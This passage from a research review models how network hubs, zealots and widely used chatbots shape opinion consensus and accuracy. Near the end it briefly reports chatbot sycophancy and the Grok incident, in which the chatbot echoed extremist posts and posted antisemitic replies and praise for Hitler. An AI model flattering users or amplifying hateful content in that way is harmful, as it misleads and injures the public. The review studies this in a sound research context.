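| Random links | 10 | no | 0.007 ± 0.050 |
| Scale-free | 10 | yes | 0.014 ± 0.026 |

The estimate for the scale-free network is indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, a large enough population would reach consensus however narrow-minded its members were. But the random network gives the same result without any hubs, and Schawe and colleagues conclude that the degree distribution is not the cause.

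They attribute the effect to bridges, chains of a few people whose opinions lie between those of two large clusters. When everyone hears everyone, people in the middle quickly join one cluster or the other, and the clusters lose contact. On a sparse random network, someone in the middle may hear only one member of a cluster and one person further along the chain. These opposing pulls balance, so the person stays in between and slowly draws the clusters together. In a scale-free population of 16,384 with a tolerance of 0.14, two clusters formed quickly, and a few people between them then pulled them together over thousands of rounds.

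Long-range links also make consensus easier to reach in this model. Rewiring 1% of the grid's links lowered the tolerance needed for consensus from 0.080 to 0.065. In the affective-polarisation model, however, enough rewiring destroys consensus, so the same change to a network can have opposite effects depending on how people change their minds.

However, the time to consensus grows without bound as the population increases, and Schawe and colleagues suggest that real societies may never get past the divided stage that comes first. A few people with extreme opinions can also stay outside the main cluster, and unanimity still requires a tolerance of about 0.5. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch version, where people meet in pairs, sparse networks lower the necessary tolerance but not to zero. The study is therefore good evidence that sparse, random contact can help narrow-minded people agree, but it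 is poor evidence that hubs help them do so.

### Holding a common opinion despite noise

Hubs have a more distinctive effect when people make random errors. Physicists study this with the Ising model, originally a model of magnetism, in which people tend to side with the majority of their neighbours but sometimes do the opposite. In a common version, a person says yes with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(m/T))

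where m is the number of neighbours who say yes minus the number who say no, T is the level of noise, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When T is small, people nearly always follow the majority, and when it is very large they are almost tossing a coin. In most networks the population loses any common lean once the noise passes a certain level. Sood and colleagues cite earlier work showing that on scale-free networks a common lean can survive any amount of noise.

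A rough mean-field calculation shows why. Suppose the population leans slightly towards yes. Someone with k neighbours sees a majority proportional to k and, under heavy noise, leans towards yes by an amount proportional to k/T. That person in turn influences k others, so their contribution to the common lean is proportional to k²/T. Adding up these contributions, the lean sustains itself as long as

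T < (average squared degree) / (average degree)

If a million people have nine links each, the limit on the noise they can withstand is 9. In the heavy-tailed network above, with a smallest degree of 3 and the same average, it is about 300. In infinite networks with an exponent of 3 or less, the average squared degree is infinite, and so is the limit.

However, a surviving lean towards one opinion is much weaker than consensus. At a noise level of 100, a person whose nine neighbours all say yes says yes only about 54% of the time. The largest hubs firmly agree with one another, but almost everyone else answers nearly at random.

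### Copying the hub or talking to it

A hub's power in the voter model depends on people copying their neighbours. Sood and colleagues compared this with a push rule, under which a random person imposes their opinion on a random neighbour. The two rules are equivalent when everyone has the same number of neighbours, but they give opposite results for hubs.

The clearest example is a star network in which 100 people each know only one central person. The centre starts with yes and the other hundred start with no. Everyone reconsiders about once per round, and under the copying rule the hundred can only copy the centre. By the time the centre first reconsiders, half of the others have switched to yes on average, so it has an even chance of copying a yes. The centre's original opinion also has an even chance of winning in the end, because an opinion's chance of winning equals its share of all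 link ends, and the centre has 100 of the 200.

A star also reaches agreement very quickly. Its effective population size is about 4, however many people surround the centre, so the formula gives roughly three rounds. Unanimity takes somewhat longer because everyone needs a turn to copy the centre. Among a million people, the last person gets that turn after about 14 rounds.

Under the push rule, the centre imposes its opinion on one person per round, while the hundred people around it each impose theirs on the centre. An opinion's chance of winning now depends on the sum of 1/degree over the people who hold it. The centre contributes 1/100 and the others contribute 1 each, so if only the centre holds an opinion, that opinion has a 1 in 10,001 chance of winning. With a million people around the centre, the chance is about one in a trillion, compared with one half under copying.

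Hubs don't speed up agreement under the push rule either. The heavy-tailed population of a million takes about 1.8 times as long to agree as a population in which everyone has the same degree.

A hub gets its power from the people who consult it, but having to listen to others reduces that power. When links are mutual, the hub listens to the same people who consult it, and the update rule determines which role matters more. When links run one way, the two groups can be different. Avena and colleagues found that on such networks, the way listeners are distributed among members determines how the time to consensus grows with the population, while the number of people each member listens to changes that time only by a constant factor. A prominent social media account is more like the hub in the copying model than the hub in the push model, because a single post can reach all its followers and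 the account doesn't have to read their replies.

Stubbornness strengthens such a hub further. Redner showed that in a voter model where everyone knows everyone, a person's weight is inversely proportional to how readily they change their mind. The same reasoning applies to the star. If the centre accepts only one in ten of the changes that others would accept, its chance of winning rises from one half to 10/11. If it never changes its mind, it always wins. Stubborn people also slow agreement, since the population cannot become unanimous until the most stubborn person on the losing side gives way.

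Most hubs are far less powerful than the centre of a star. In the heavy-tailed network of a million people, the largest hub has about 30,000 of the nine million link ends. If it disagrees with everyone else under the copying rule, its opinion wins about once in 300 tries, which is too rare to count as control but thousands of times more often than an ordinary member's would.

Other people's opinions can also limit a hub's influence. In *Opinion formation at Ising social networks*, Bukina and Shepelyansky (2025) simulated a majority rule on a collaboration network of 379 scientists. They gave two prominent members, the network scientists Newman and Barabási, fixed and opposite opinions. When everyone else started without an opinion, Newman's side won 64% of the network on average. When a third scientist, Solé, started on Barabási's side but remained free to switch, Newman's share fell to 33%.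 Solé had this large effect because he is the main link between Newman and a large part of the network.

Bukina and Shepelyansky then gave everyone else a random opinion and a small initial influence on their neighbours. The two fixed hubs shaped the outcome only while this influence was below about 2.2% of their own. Above that level, the population stayed close to its initial even split. The exact figure depends on how much persuasion people need before they change their minds, which the modellers set by hand.

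### Agreeing on the hub's mistake

In the voter model no opinion is better than another. For a question with a correct answer, it also matters whether the population agrees on the truth. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied this with DeGroot averaging. Everyone starts with the truth plus an independent random error, and the errors average zero. The final consensus is

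s₁ × (first person's initial estimate) + s₂ × (second person's initial estimate) + …

where the influences s₁, s₂ and so on add up to 1. As the population grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, one person's error keeps a fixed weight, and no number of additional people can cancel it out.

If links are mutual and people weight their neighbours equally, a person's influence is their degree divided by the sum of all degrees. The test therefore depends on the biggest hub's share of all link ends, not its number of links. In the heavy-tailed network of a million people, this share is about 0.3%, and it falls to a tenth of that when the population grows a thousandfold, so the network passes. A star fails because its centre always has half of the influence. Networks with an exponent below 2 also fail, because their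 largest hub keeps a substantial share of the links at any size.

The typical error in a finite population follows from the same weights. It equals the error of an independent crowd with 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …) members, and when influence is proportional to degree, this number is

N × (average degree)² / (average squared degree)

which is the effective population size from the voter model. A million people with equal degrees reduce a single person's typical error to a thousandth. The heavy-tailed million are only as accurate as 30,000 independent people and reduce it to about 1/170. A star of any size is as accurate as about four people and reduces it only to a half. Hubs thus shorten the voter model's wait by the same factor by which they reduce the number of independent judgements behind a DeGroot consensus.

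In general, though, you can't tell how accurate a group is from how quickly its members agree. Golub and Jackson show that societies can combine any speed of learning with any degree of accuracy. If everyone gives equal weight to everyone, they agree after one round, and in a large population the view they agree on is close to the truth. They also agree after one round if everyone listens only to one person, but then they all adopt that person's error.

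One-way attention creates a similar problem without a single dominant hub. A small group can mislead a society of any size if everyone outside it gives the group at least some fixed share of their attention, directly or through others. Suppose the truth is 0, the group starts at 1, everyone else starts at 0, and everyone gives the group a tenth of their weight. After one round, everyone else has moved to 0.1. Only the group could lead them back to 0, and a group influential enough to do that is also influential enough to mislead them.

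Golub and Jackson's test assumes that everyone starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and divides the network into territories, one around each informed person. That person's weight in the consensus is roughly the territory's share of all link ends. A few informed people with large territories may outweigh the rest, so a network that passes the test can still lose much of the available information.

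Hubs can also make it harder for a better idea to spread. Sood and colleagues changed the copying rule so that people who hold the better of two opinions are a little less likely to reconsider it. When everyone has the same degree, an opinion with a 1% advantage that starts with one random person in a large population takes over about 1% of the time. Hubs multiply this chance by the same fraction as before, which gives about 0.03% in the heavy-tailed network of a million people. Most people are not hubs, so a new idea usually starts with someone whom few others copy and who soon copies a better-connected neighbour. An idea that starts with a hub is much more likely to take over.

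### An experiment with groups of forty

These results concern simulated people. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the effect of a hub on real people. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to 13 decentralised networks, 13 centralised networks or 8 control groups. Each network had 40 people. In the decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. Each centralised network was a star, with one person in the centre connected to the other 39. Members of the control groups received no information about other people's answers.

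Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar, or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They first answered alone. Then, twice, they saw the average of their neighbours' answers and could revise their own. More accurate answers earned more money, up to $2.50 for an exact one. The screens looked the same in both kinds of network, so nothing identified the central person as an authority.

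In the decentralised groups, the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations. The error of the group average also fell by about 11%, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. Simple DeGroot averaging would have left the average unchanged in these networks, because everyone had equal influence. The average probably improved because people with better first answers revised them less.

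The centralised groups did worse. Their estimates were more likely to become less accurate, according to *Cultural selection shapes network structure*. The theory predicts this, because each of the 39 outer members saw only the centre's answer, and the centre was a random participant. Across all the groups, only about 35% of participants gave a first answer closer to the truth than their group's average. A randomly chosen centre was therefore more likely to pull the group's estimate away from the truth than towards it.

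The experiment is the most direct evidence in this section that a hub can spoil a group's judgement, but it compared two extremes. The stars also averaged 1.95 links per person instead of 4, so the two kinds of group differed in more than centralisation. Becker and colleagues isolated centralisation only in simulations, by holding the number of links constant, and found that its effect changed gradually between the extremes. Participants in the experiment could revise only twice, so it shows early influence rather than a final consensus.

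Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property that governs the wisdom of crowds. The quality of the crowd's first answers also matters. If most people make the same mistake, their average preserves it, and a well-informed hub could correct them. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* uses the distribution of a crowd's first estimates to measure how suited the crowd is to centralised influence. It reports that this measure predicts results well.

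Real hubs also differ from the randomly chosen centres in the experiment. People may follow someone because that person knows more, or for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as fame. An AI system that gathered everyone's views before answering would be another kind of hub. The person at the centre of each of Becker and colleagues' star networks had some of this advantage, because they saw the average of the 39 other answers before each revision. But the others had already seen the centre's first guess by the time the centre could revise it.

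## The case that hubs matter less than the people who listen

In the voter model, a person who consults a hub may adopt its opinion immediately. In other models, people change their opinion only once enough of their contacts have changed theirs, so a hub's opinion often spreads no further than the hub's own contacts. How far it spreads in these models depends mainly on how many people are easy to convince and whether they know one another.

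### Why either almost anyone can start a cascade or nobody can

Marketing and media researchers have long believed that a well-connected minority shapes public opinion. In the 1950s the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that the mass media influence these "opinion leaders", who then influence everyone else. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Watts and Dodds tested the idea by simulating populations of 10,000.

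In Watts and Dodds's simulation, everyone starts with option A and switches to B once the share of their contacts who have chosen B reaches a threshold, which averages 18% in the main runs. One person switches first, and the simulation counts how many follow. Watts and Dodds defined influentials as the 10% of people who influence the most others. They compared cascades started by influentials with cascades started by average people.

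At a threshold of 18%, one convert is enough to persuade anyone with up to five contacts, because one in five is 20%. Someone with six contacts needs two converts. Watts and Dodds use the term "early adopters" for people whom a single contact can persuade. A cascade spreads widely only if enough early adopters know one another. Once they have switched, most other people have several converted contacts and follow.

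Whether the early adopters form such a chain depends on how many contacts people have on average. In a random network with this threshold, each contact that a convert makes leads to an average of 0.98 further contacts if people have one link on average, 1.94 if they have three, 1.33 if they have five and 0.91 if they have six. The cascade grows when the number of further contacts is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. It dies out in very sparse networks because people are easy to persuade but know too few others, and in dense networks because people have too many unconverted contacts.

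Between these limits, a well-connected starter is only slightly more likely to set off a large cascade. At an average of three links, each contact has about a 69% chance of setting one off, so a person with three contacts succeeds about 97% of the time and a person with six succeeds 99.9% of the time. Influentials in this network have about six contacts, and Watts and Dodds found that the cascades influentials started were barely larger than average. They compare this to forest fires, which any spark can start, but only in the right conditions.

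Influentials could still matter by spreading cascades that others start, but early adopters were on average less connected than influentials at every network density. In dense networks, early adopters had fewer contacts than the average person, because only people with few contacts can be persuaded by a single adopter. Watts and Dodds conclude that large cascades usually depend on easily influenced people influencing one another.

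### When hubs did make a difference

Hubs mattered more where cascades were only just possible. If each contact has a 1% chance of setting off a large cascade, someone with six contacts is nearly twice as likely to start one as someone with three. In a narrow range of dense networks, hubs' advantage in cascade size exceeded their advantage in number of contacts.

Larger hubs had a stronger effect. Watts and Dodds built a network in which people still had three contacts on average, but the largest hub had 119 instead of 12. In the sparsest networks that allowed cascades, the best-connected 10% started cascades more than ten times the average size, though they had only about six times the average number of contacts. But cascades became smaller overall. Even the best-connected 10% started less successful cascades, on average, than ordinary people did in the network without large hubs, because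 early adopters now had fewer contacts to pass things on to.

Watts and Dodds also tried a rule modelled on disease, in which every meeting with a convert has the same chance of persuading someone. Hubs are easier to persuade under this rule because they meet more converts. The largest hubs were among the first to adopt in sparse networks, but the most connected 10% of people never started cascades in proportion to their contacts.

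Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, also found that starting with the hubs can limit how far a behaviour spreads. In populations of 100 with seven links per person and a threshold of 15%, they made the ten best-connected people adopt first. Everyone eventually followed in a random network, but only a little over half did in a scale-free one. They suggest that hubs reach many people at the edge of the network whose other contacts don't reinforce the message. At thresholds of 30% or more, the behaviour did not spread at all.

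The paper's field evidence is weaker than its simulations. It reanalysed a trial in Honduras that targeted the best-connected 5% of villagers, promoting chlorine for water purification in nine villages and multivitamins in nine others. The paper treats chlorine as the behaviour that needs more reinforcement, and reports that fewer people took it up where links were more concentrated on hubs. For vitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive. But the paper measured concentration by fitting a power law to the number of links each villager had, and interpreted a larger exponent as more concentration. A larger exponent means fewer large hubs, so unless the scale was reversed, chlorine uptake was higher where links were more concentrated. The simulations avoid this problem because they set the concentration directly.

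### People who need more than one source

Watts and Dodds express the threshold as a share of contacts, so a person whose only contact is a hub follows it immediately. The result changes if people need a certain number of sources rather than a share. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) use the term complex contagion for anything that people adopt only after contact with at least two adopters. They give four reasons why people might wait: the behaviour may be worthwhile only if others join in, a surprising claim is more credible from several people, other people's participation makes an act seem legitimate, and excitement builds in groups.

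Suppose 16 people stand in a circle, each knows the two nearest people on each side, and each adopts an idea only after two people they know have adopted it. Persons 1 and 2 start with the idea. Person 3 knows both and adopts it, then person 4 adopts it from 2 and 3, and the idea spreads around the circle in both directions. Suppose we also link person 1 to person 9. If one contact were enough, person 9 would adopt the idea at once and start spreading it on the far side of the circle. Because everyone needs two, person 9 won't adopt it until another of their contacts does.

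Replacing local links with long ones can even stop the spread. If person 2 swaps the link to person 4 for a link to person 10, persons 4 and 5 each have only one source, person 3. The idea can still reach them from the other direction, but a second gap there would block it.

Centola and Macy found the same effect in a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each. When people adopted only after two of their contacts had, a few random links sped up the spread. But once about 10% of links were random, cascades almost always failed, where before they had almost always reached everyone. Hubs made the spread easier to disrupt. In a tightly clustered scale-free network of the same size, making just 0.1% of the links random stopped nearly all cascades.

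Under this rule, a single hub cannot spread its view alone, because people need at least two sources before they change. In a star where 100 people know only the centre, none of them follows it. Under the voter model's copying rule, the same centre's view won half the time. Centola and Macy allow one exception, a hub that can compel its contacts to change without reinforcement.

Some evidence from online news fits this view, although it concerns stories that need only one source to spread. *Influential Networks* (Centola, 2019) describes stories that spread from hubs with more than 100,000 followers. The hubs strongly influenced their own followers, but the stories rarely travelled much further, because further spread depended on less influential people passing them on.

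The finding that long links slow the spread is less secure. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that they speed it up if people sometimes adopt after hearing from fewer sources than they usually need. In the circle, person 9 would occasionally adopt after hearing only from person 1. Centola and Macy had also added some randomness to the thresholds and found that long links still slowed the spread, but in their version adopters could change back.

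### Whether one chatbot counts as several sources

Centola and Macy count how many different sources a person hears from, not how many times the person hears the message. If each conversation with a friend has a 5% chance of persuading someone, ten conversations have about a 40% chance. But someone who needs to hear from two sources will not be persuaded by one friend, however many times they talk.

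By this definition, repeated conversations with one chatbot count as one source. Most of the reasons for waiting support counting them that way. Asking the same system again provides no independent confirmation, and a chatbot can't join a protest or make a new technology more useful by adopting it. But in practice, the count depends on what people regard as separate sources. They may count two companies' chatbots as two sources, or an answer that cites three websites as several. A friend who repeats a chatbot's answer also looks like an independent source.

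A chatbot that everyone consults could matter even as a single source. If all 16 people in the circle had heard the idea from it and counted it as one source, each would need only one more source to adopt it. Person 1 could then start the spread alone, and the link to person 9 would work as a shortcut. The chatbot would persuade nobody by itself, but it would make the idea spread as easily as news. This holds only if people give what a chatbot says as much weight as a friend's example, and we cannot learn from the model whether they do.

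### Small groups that refuse to change

People without any extra connections can overturn an agreement if enough of them persist. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who kept using a different one.

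In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% were. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

The researchers' model explains why the change is so sudden. People choose the name that has worked best with recent partners, and a memory of about 12 rounds fits the data. The chance that more than half of someone's last 12 partners were confederates is about 1 in 70 when confederates make up 25% of the group, but about 1 in 1,500 at 15%. Each person who switches names then makes others more likely to switch.

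These groups had no hubs, because everyone met random partners. The minority's power came from its numbers and persistence. The experiment also measures one kind of fragility directly, because the agreement withstood a minority of 21% but collapsed at 25%.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. Their participants also had no personal attachment to the name they used, unlike people with political opinions. In simulations by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, far smaller numbers of stubborn extremists were enough to split a population, which is easier than converting it.

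*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes later experiments showing that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point. It also describes 2025 work in which groups of AI agents formed conventions and committed minorities overturned them, but notes that such agents behave inconsistently and show biases when they stand in for people.

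### A billion simulated people

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of hubs with AI agents, in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. They gave a billion agents profiles based on a worldwide survey and placed them in a scale-free network. The 20% with the most links were influencers, who could influence the other 80% but could not be influenced themselves. In each of 100 rounds, a random 1% of influencers spoke to all their contacts among the other 80%.

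The first statement was that AI automation would lead to mass unemployment. When half the influencers agreed and half were neutral, the population moved towards agreement. When half disagreed and half were neutral, it moved towards neutrality instead of disagreement. When the researchers repeated the first mix with other statements, the population moved towards agreeing that short videos reduce attention spans, towards neutrality about a city on Mars within 50 years, and towards disagreeing that the Earth is flat. Guan and colleagues conclude that influencers cannot steer a population in any direction they like, because the result also depends on what people already find plausible.

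The simulation is only a mild test of hubs. In a network of this kind, the top 20% includes agents with about seven links, compared with an average of six. Each influencer spoke about once on average, and half of them were neutral in both of the skewed versions. The simulation doesn't show what a few enormous hubs could do by repeating one message. The influencers' opinions also had a lasting effect, helping determine where opinions settled in runs of 5,000 rounds.

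Guan and colleagues also compared networks with and without hubs, using 1,000 agents who could all speak and listen. Hubs made little difference, but density mattered a lot. Opinions stayed about as spread out as at the start in networks with six or fewer links per agent, and moved closer together in networks with 54. The number of messages probably explains much of density's effect. By a rough count, agents in the sparse networks heard at most two or three messages each over the whole run, compared with more than 20 in the dense ones.

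The simulated people's resistance to the claim that the Earth is flat comes from a language model's predictions of how people respond. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generated about 400,000 sample conversations for each topic, and a smaller model trained on them determined how the billion simulated people reacted. On unemployment, the two models differed by 8.6 percentage points in how often a conversation changed someone's mind. For the statement about short videos, switching the conversations from Chinese to French changed that rate by 4.7 points.

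Repeated runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01%, but this consistency is not evidence that they are accurate. A larger population averages out chance, but it doesn't correct errors in how the agents react. Simulations can suggest experiments and show what would follow if people reacted in a certain way, but they can't show that real people react that way. Guan and colleagues say their results are hypotheses to test.

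### Sources that don't need a cascade

Most of these models describe opinions passing from person to person. Watts and Dodds deliberately left out media figures such as Oprah Winfrey, and they considered popular bloggers closer to newspaper columnists than to acquaintances. Their results therefore don't show that a source with direct access to millions of people has little influence. Such a source can influence its audience even if no one in it passes anything on.

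Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, added a source of this kind to a network. In each round, a person who has not yet adopted something does so with probability

α + β × (share of neighbours who have adopted)

where β is the strength of word of mouth and α is the strength of outside influences such as advertising, mass media and internet search. They compared cascades that started with the most central person with cascades that started with a random one.

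Without outside influence, adoption spread to half of a 1,000-person network with hubs more than twice as fast when it started with a central person. In two real email networks, the advantage was about tenfold. The advantage shrank sharply at the lowest level of advertising tested, which was 0.26% of a reference level, the amount needed to reach everyone within 100 rounds in half of the trials. In the 1,000-person network, that is roughly one person persuaded by advertising every five or six rounds. At 3% of the reference level, the advantage had almost vanished. Advertising starts the spread in many places at once, so the first adopter's position hardly matters.

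This result weakens the case that ordinary hubs matter, but not the case that a source reaching everyone does. A widely used chatbot resembles the advertising in this model more than a central person, and its effect would depend on α, which experiments on chatbot persuasion can help to estimate. However, the model's assumptions favor such a source, because adopters never change back, no rival source argues the opposite, and everyone is equally open to direct influence. The model therefore leaves out people who do not listen.

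## Where models of people influencing people stop fitting chatbots

Researchers built these models to describe people, using assumptions that are roughly true of friends and colleagues. Friends listen as well as talk, have time for only so many people, and change their minds one at a time. Chatbots differ on all of these points and on several others. Some results about hubs therefore don't hold when the hub is a chatbot, though others fit chatbots better than people.

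### Talking to everyone and listening to almost no one

In most of the models, links run both ways, so the people a hub influences also influence the hub. A chatbot also responds to what its user types, and its tendency to agree with or flatter the user, which researchers call sycophancy, may make it give way too easily. But when it gives way to one user, other users don't see it. Users as a group can change the views it expresses only if the company retrains it on what they write or how they rate its answers.

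Results that limit a hub's power because people can influence it in return don't apply to chatbots. Under the push rule, for example, the centre of a star almost never wins, because everyone around it keeps imposing their own opinion on it, which a chatbot's users can't do. The copying rule fits better, in the version where the centre never changes its opinion and always wins.

Golub and Jackson's test of a crowd's accuracy still applies, and a population that relies on one chatbot fails it. If everyone gives some weight to a single source that nobody influences, DeGroot averaging brings them all to that source's opinion, whatever they first believed. A million people are then exactly as accurate as the chatbot, which may be an improvement, since a chatbot is trained on far more text than anyone could read.

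Out, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, calculated how much a media source's influence depends on whether it updates its own opinion, when people stay partly attached to their first opinions. Suppose a million people have ten contacts each and an average opinion of 0.5. A media source reaches all of them, starts with an opinion of 0.6, and counts for slightly more than one contact. By their formula, the source raises the average to about 0.55 if it never changes its opinion, but raises it by less than a millionth if it updates like everyone else, because the million people pull the source's opinion towards their own.

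In July 2025, users' posts did sway one chatbot, Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and answers questions in public on X. An update made it "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced the instructions that xAI blamed, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported. But Grok echoed the posts it was responding to, not the average opinion on X, so the models' two-way links still describe it poorly.

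A human hub also has limited attention. Someone with 5,000 friends can't have a long talk with each of them every week, and under the push rule a hub reaches only one person per round. A company can run as many copies of a chatbot as its computers allow, so one user's long conversation need not shorten anyone else's. Results that depend on a hub dividing limited attention among many people don't apply to chatbots either.

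Users still have limited attention. In DeGroot averaging, each person's weights add up to 1, so a chatbot gains weight only when other sources lose it. The share of weight each user gives the chatbot matters, not the number of users. In the rest of this section, β is that share and is unrelated to the hate weight in the affective-polarisation model.

### One stubborn voice, or two that disagree

Theorists have long studied stubborn agents, or zealots. Mobilia added one to the voter model in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* The zealot can waver but keeps returning to the same opinion. If people stand in an infinite line or on an infinite flat grid, everyone eventually adopts this opinion, although on the grid this happens extremely slowly. On a three-dimensional grid, the zealot's influence weakens in proportion to distance and hardly affects people far away.

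Tracing an opinion backwards explains the difference. Ana copied Ben, who had earlier copied Carl, and so on, which makes the trail a random walk through the network. On a line or a flat grid, the walk always reaches the zealot, who never changes opinion, but in three dimensions it may never get there. In a finite, connected population, every trail eventually reaches the zealot, so a single zealot eventually brings everyone to the same opinion.

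A chatbot that everyone consults is one step away from everybody. If people copy it a tenth of the time, and we trace an opinion back through the people it was copied from, each step has a one in ten chance of ending at the chatbot. 99% of these trails end there within 44 steps, however large the population is. A million people who all know one another, starting from an even split, need about 690,000 rounds to agree without a chatbot. With one, about 99% of them share its opinion after about 45 rounds.

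A second stubborn source that disagrees with the first makes consensus impossible. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) models opposed zealots in a population where everyone knows everyone. With one zealot on each side, every split of opinion is equally likely in the long run. With more on each side, the population stays close to an even split, and how close depends on the number of zealots, not the size of the population. By the paper's formula, 51 zealots on each side typically keep a million people within about five percentage points of an even split. When the sides have unequal numbers of zealots, the average split matches their ratio. With 120 zealots against 60, about two thirds of the population sides with the 120 on average.

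Small numbers of zealots take a very long time to have this effect. The influence of the starting split fades at a rate equal to the zealots' share of the population. With 102 zealots among a million people, this takes about 10,000 rounds, or 27 years if everyone reconsiders once a day. Two opposed chatbots that together get a tenth of everyone's attention have the same effect as about 111,000 zealots, and take about ten rounds. Treating a popular chatbot as a single stubborn member of the network therefore badly understates its effect.

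In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), Acemoglu, Como and colleagues proved that opposed stubborn agents also rule out consensus when opinions lie on a scale. This holds for any network in which everyone hears from some stubborn agent, directly or through others. In their model, people meet one contact at a time and move part of the way towards that contact's opinion. In the simplest case, one person meets a source at 0 and a source at 1 equally often, and moves halfway each time. Her opinion averages 0.5 but never settles, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between the two sources. If two people stand in a line between the sources, the one nearer 0 averages 1/3 and the other averages 2/3. According to Shirzadi and colleagues, Yildiz and co-authors proved the matching result for the voter model, in which opinions settle into a lasting pattern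 of disagreement.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found that in large networks where opinions mix quickly, including power-law and small-world networks, each stubborn agent has about the same average influence on nearly everyone, so it hardly matters who is close to which agent. People may still disagree at any given moment, but two large groups don't settle at different averages, because each stubborn agent's opinion soon spreads through the whole network.

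The theorem requires the share of links that lead to stubborn agents to become very small as the population grows. This condition is reasonable for a few party leaders whom most people hear about second-hand. It fails for chatbots that people consult directly, because their share of attention is β however large the population is. Groups that consult different chatbots can therefore keep different opinions even in a well-mixed society.

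### An illustration with one chatbot and then two

An invented example, whose numbers are not estimates for real chatbots, shows how far apart two groups' opinions can stay. Groups A and B are equally large and update their opinions by DeGroot averaging. In each round, everyone gives weight β to a chatbot and the remaining 1 − β to their contacts, a share h of whom belong to their own group.

Suppose everyone uses the same chatbot, whose opinion stays at 0.8. Group A starts at 0 and group B at 1, with β = 0.1 and h = 0.95. After ten rounds the groups are at about 0.63 and 0.76, and both eventually settle at 0.8. Without the chatbot they would also have agreed, but at 0.5, so the chatbot affects what they agree on, not whether they agree. Giving the chatbot less weight slows convergence but doesn't change the final opinion. The average opinion covers 99% of the distance to the chatbot's view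 in 44 rounds when β is 0.1, and in about 460 when β is 0.01.

Now suppose that group A uses a chatbot whose opinion stays at 1, and group B uses one whose opinion stays at 0. Once the groups have settled, their average opinions a and b satisfy

a = β + (1 − β)(h a + (1 − h) b)

b = (1 − β)(h b + (1 − h) a)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap that remains for good:

a − b = β / (1 − (1 − β)(2h − 1))

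With β = 0.1, the groups end up as follows.

| Share of contacts in own group (h) | Group A | Group B | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

People give their chatbot the same weight in every row. When they mix freely, the gap equals the chatbots' direct effect. When nearly all their contacts are in their own group, they hear their chatbot's view again from friends who use it too, and the gap is about five times as large.

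The number of distinct voices and who listens to which matter more here than how many people the chatbots reach. Reach changes the size of the gap between the group averages, but there is a gap only if the chatbots differ and the two groups use them in different proportions. If only half of each group uses a chatbot, the effect on the averages is the same as halving β, and at h = 0.8 the gap falls from 0.22 to 0.12. The gap disappears if everyone uses the same chatbot, or if there are two opposed chatbots and each has the same share of users in both groups. If three quarters of each group use the chatbot on their own side and the rest use the other one, the gap is half as large as in the table.

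The gap also shrinks if the chatbots differ less. With chatbots at 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1, the groups end up only about 0.11 apart, even at h = 0.95.

Reach can matter more when sources keep shifting their positions. Out and colleagues also studied two opposed sources that stay fixed while people's opinions settle, then reposition themselves around the new average and repeat the cycle. Suppose one source always places itself 20% above the average and the other 20% below. With equal audiences, the average stays where it is. If 60% of people follow the higher source, and the other settings match the earlier example from their model, the average climbs from 0.5 to about 0.83 after 25 cycles.

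The illustration assumes that people have no attachment to their first opinions and will listen to a chatbot however much they disagree with it. If people are somewhat attached to their first opinions, a single chatbot can't bring everyone to its view, just as the source at 0.6 moved the average only from 0.5 to 0.55. Shirzadi and colleagues also describe a propaganda model with bounded confidence, in which a constant message moves only people who already partly agree with it.

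### A single opinion and a party to belong to

A hub in these models holds one opinion and shows it to all its neighbours. A chatbot may tailor its answers to each user, so one product can act like many sources. At the extreme, it would repeat each user's current opinion, which has the same effect as users giving more weight to their own views. Under DeGroot averaging, this delays agreement but doesn't prevent it. With β = 0.1 and h = 0.95, the gap between two groups takes 49 rounds to shrink to 1% of its original size, compared with 44 without the chatbot. But if the chatbot kept repeating each person's initial opinion, this would become the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and disagreement would last.

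The affective-polarisation model also assumes that everyone belongs to a party. The risk from hubs in this model doesn't apply to chatbots, because it arises when hubs recoil from their many opponents, and a chatbot doesn't recoil from its users.

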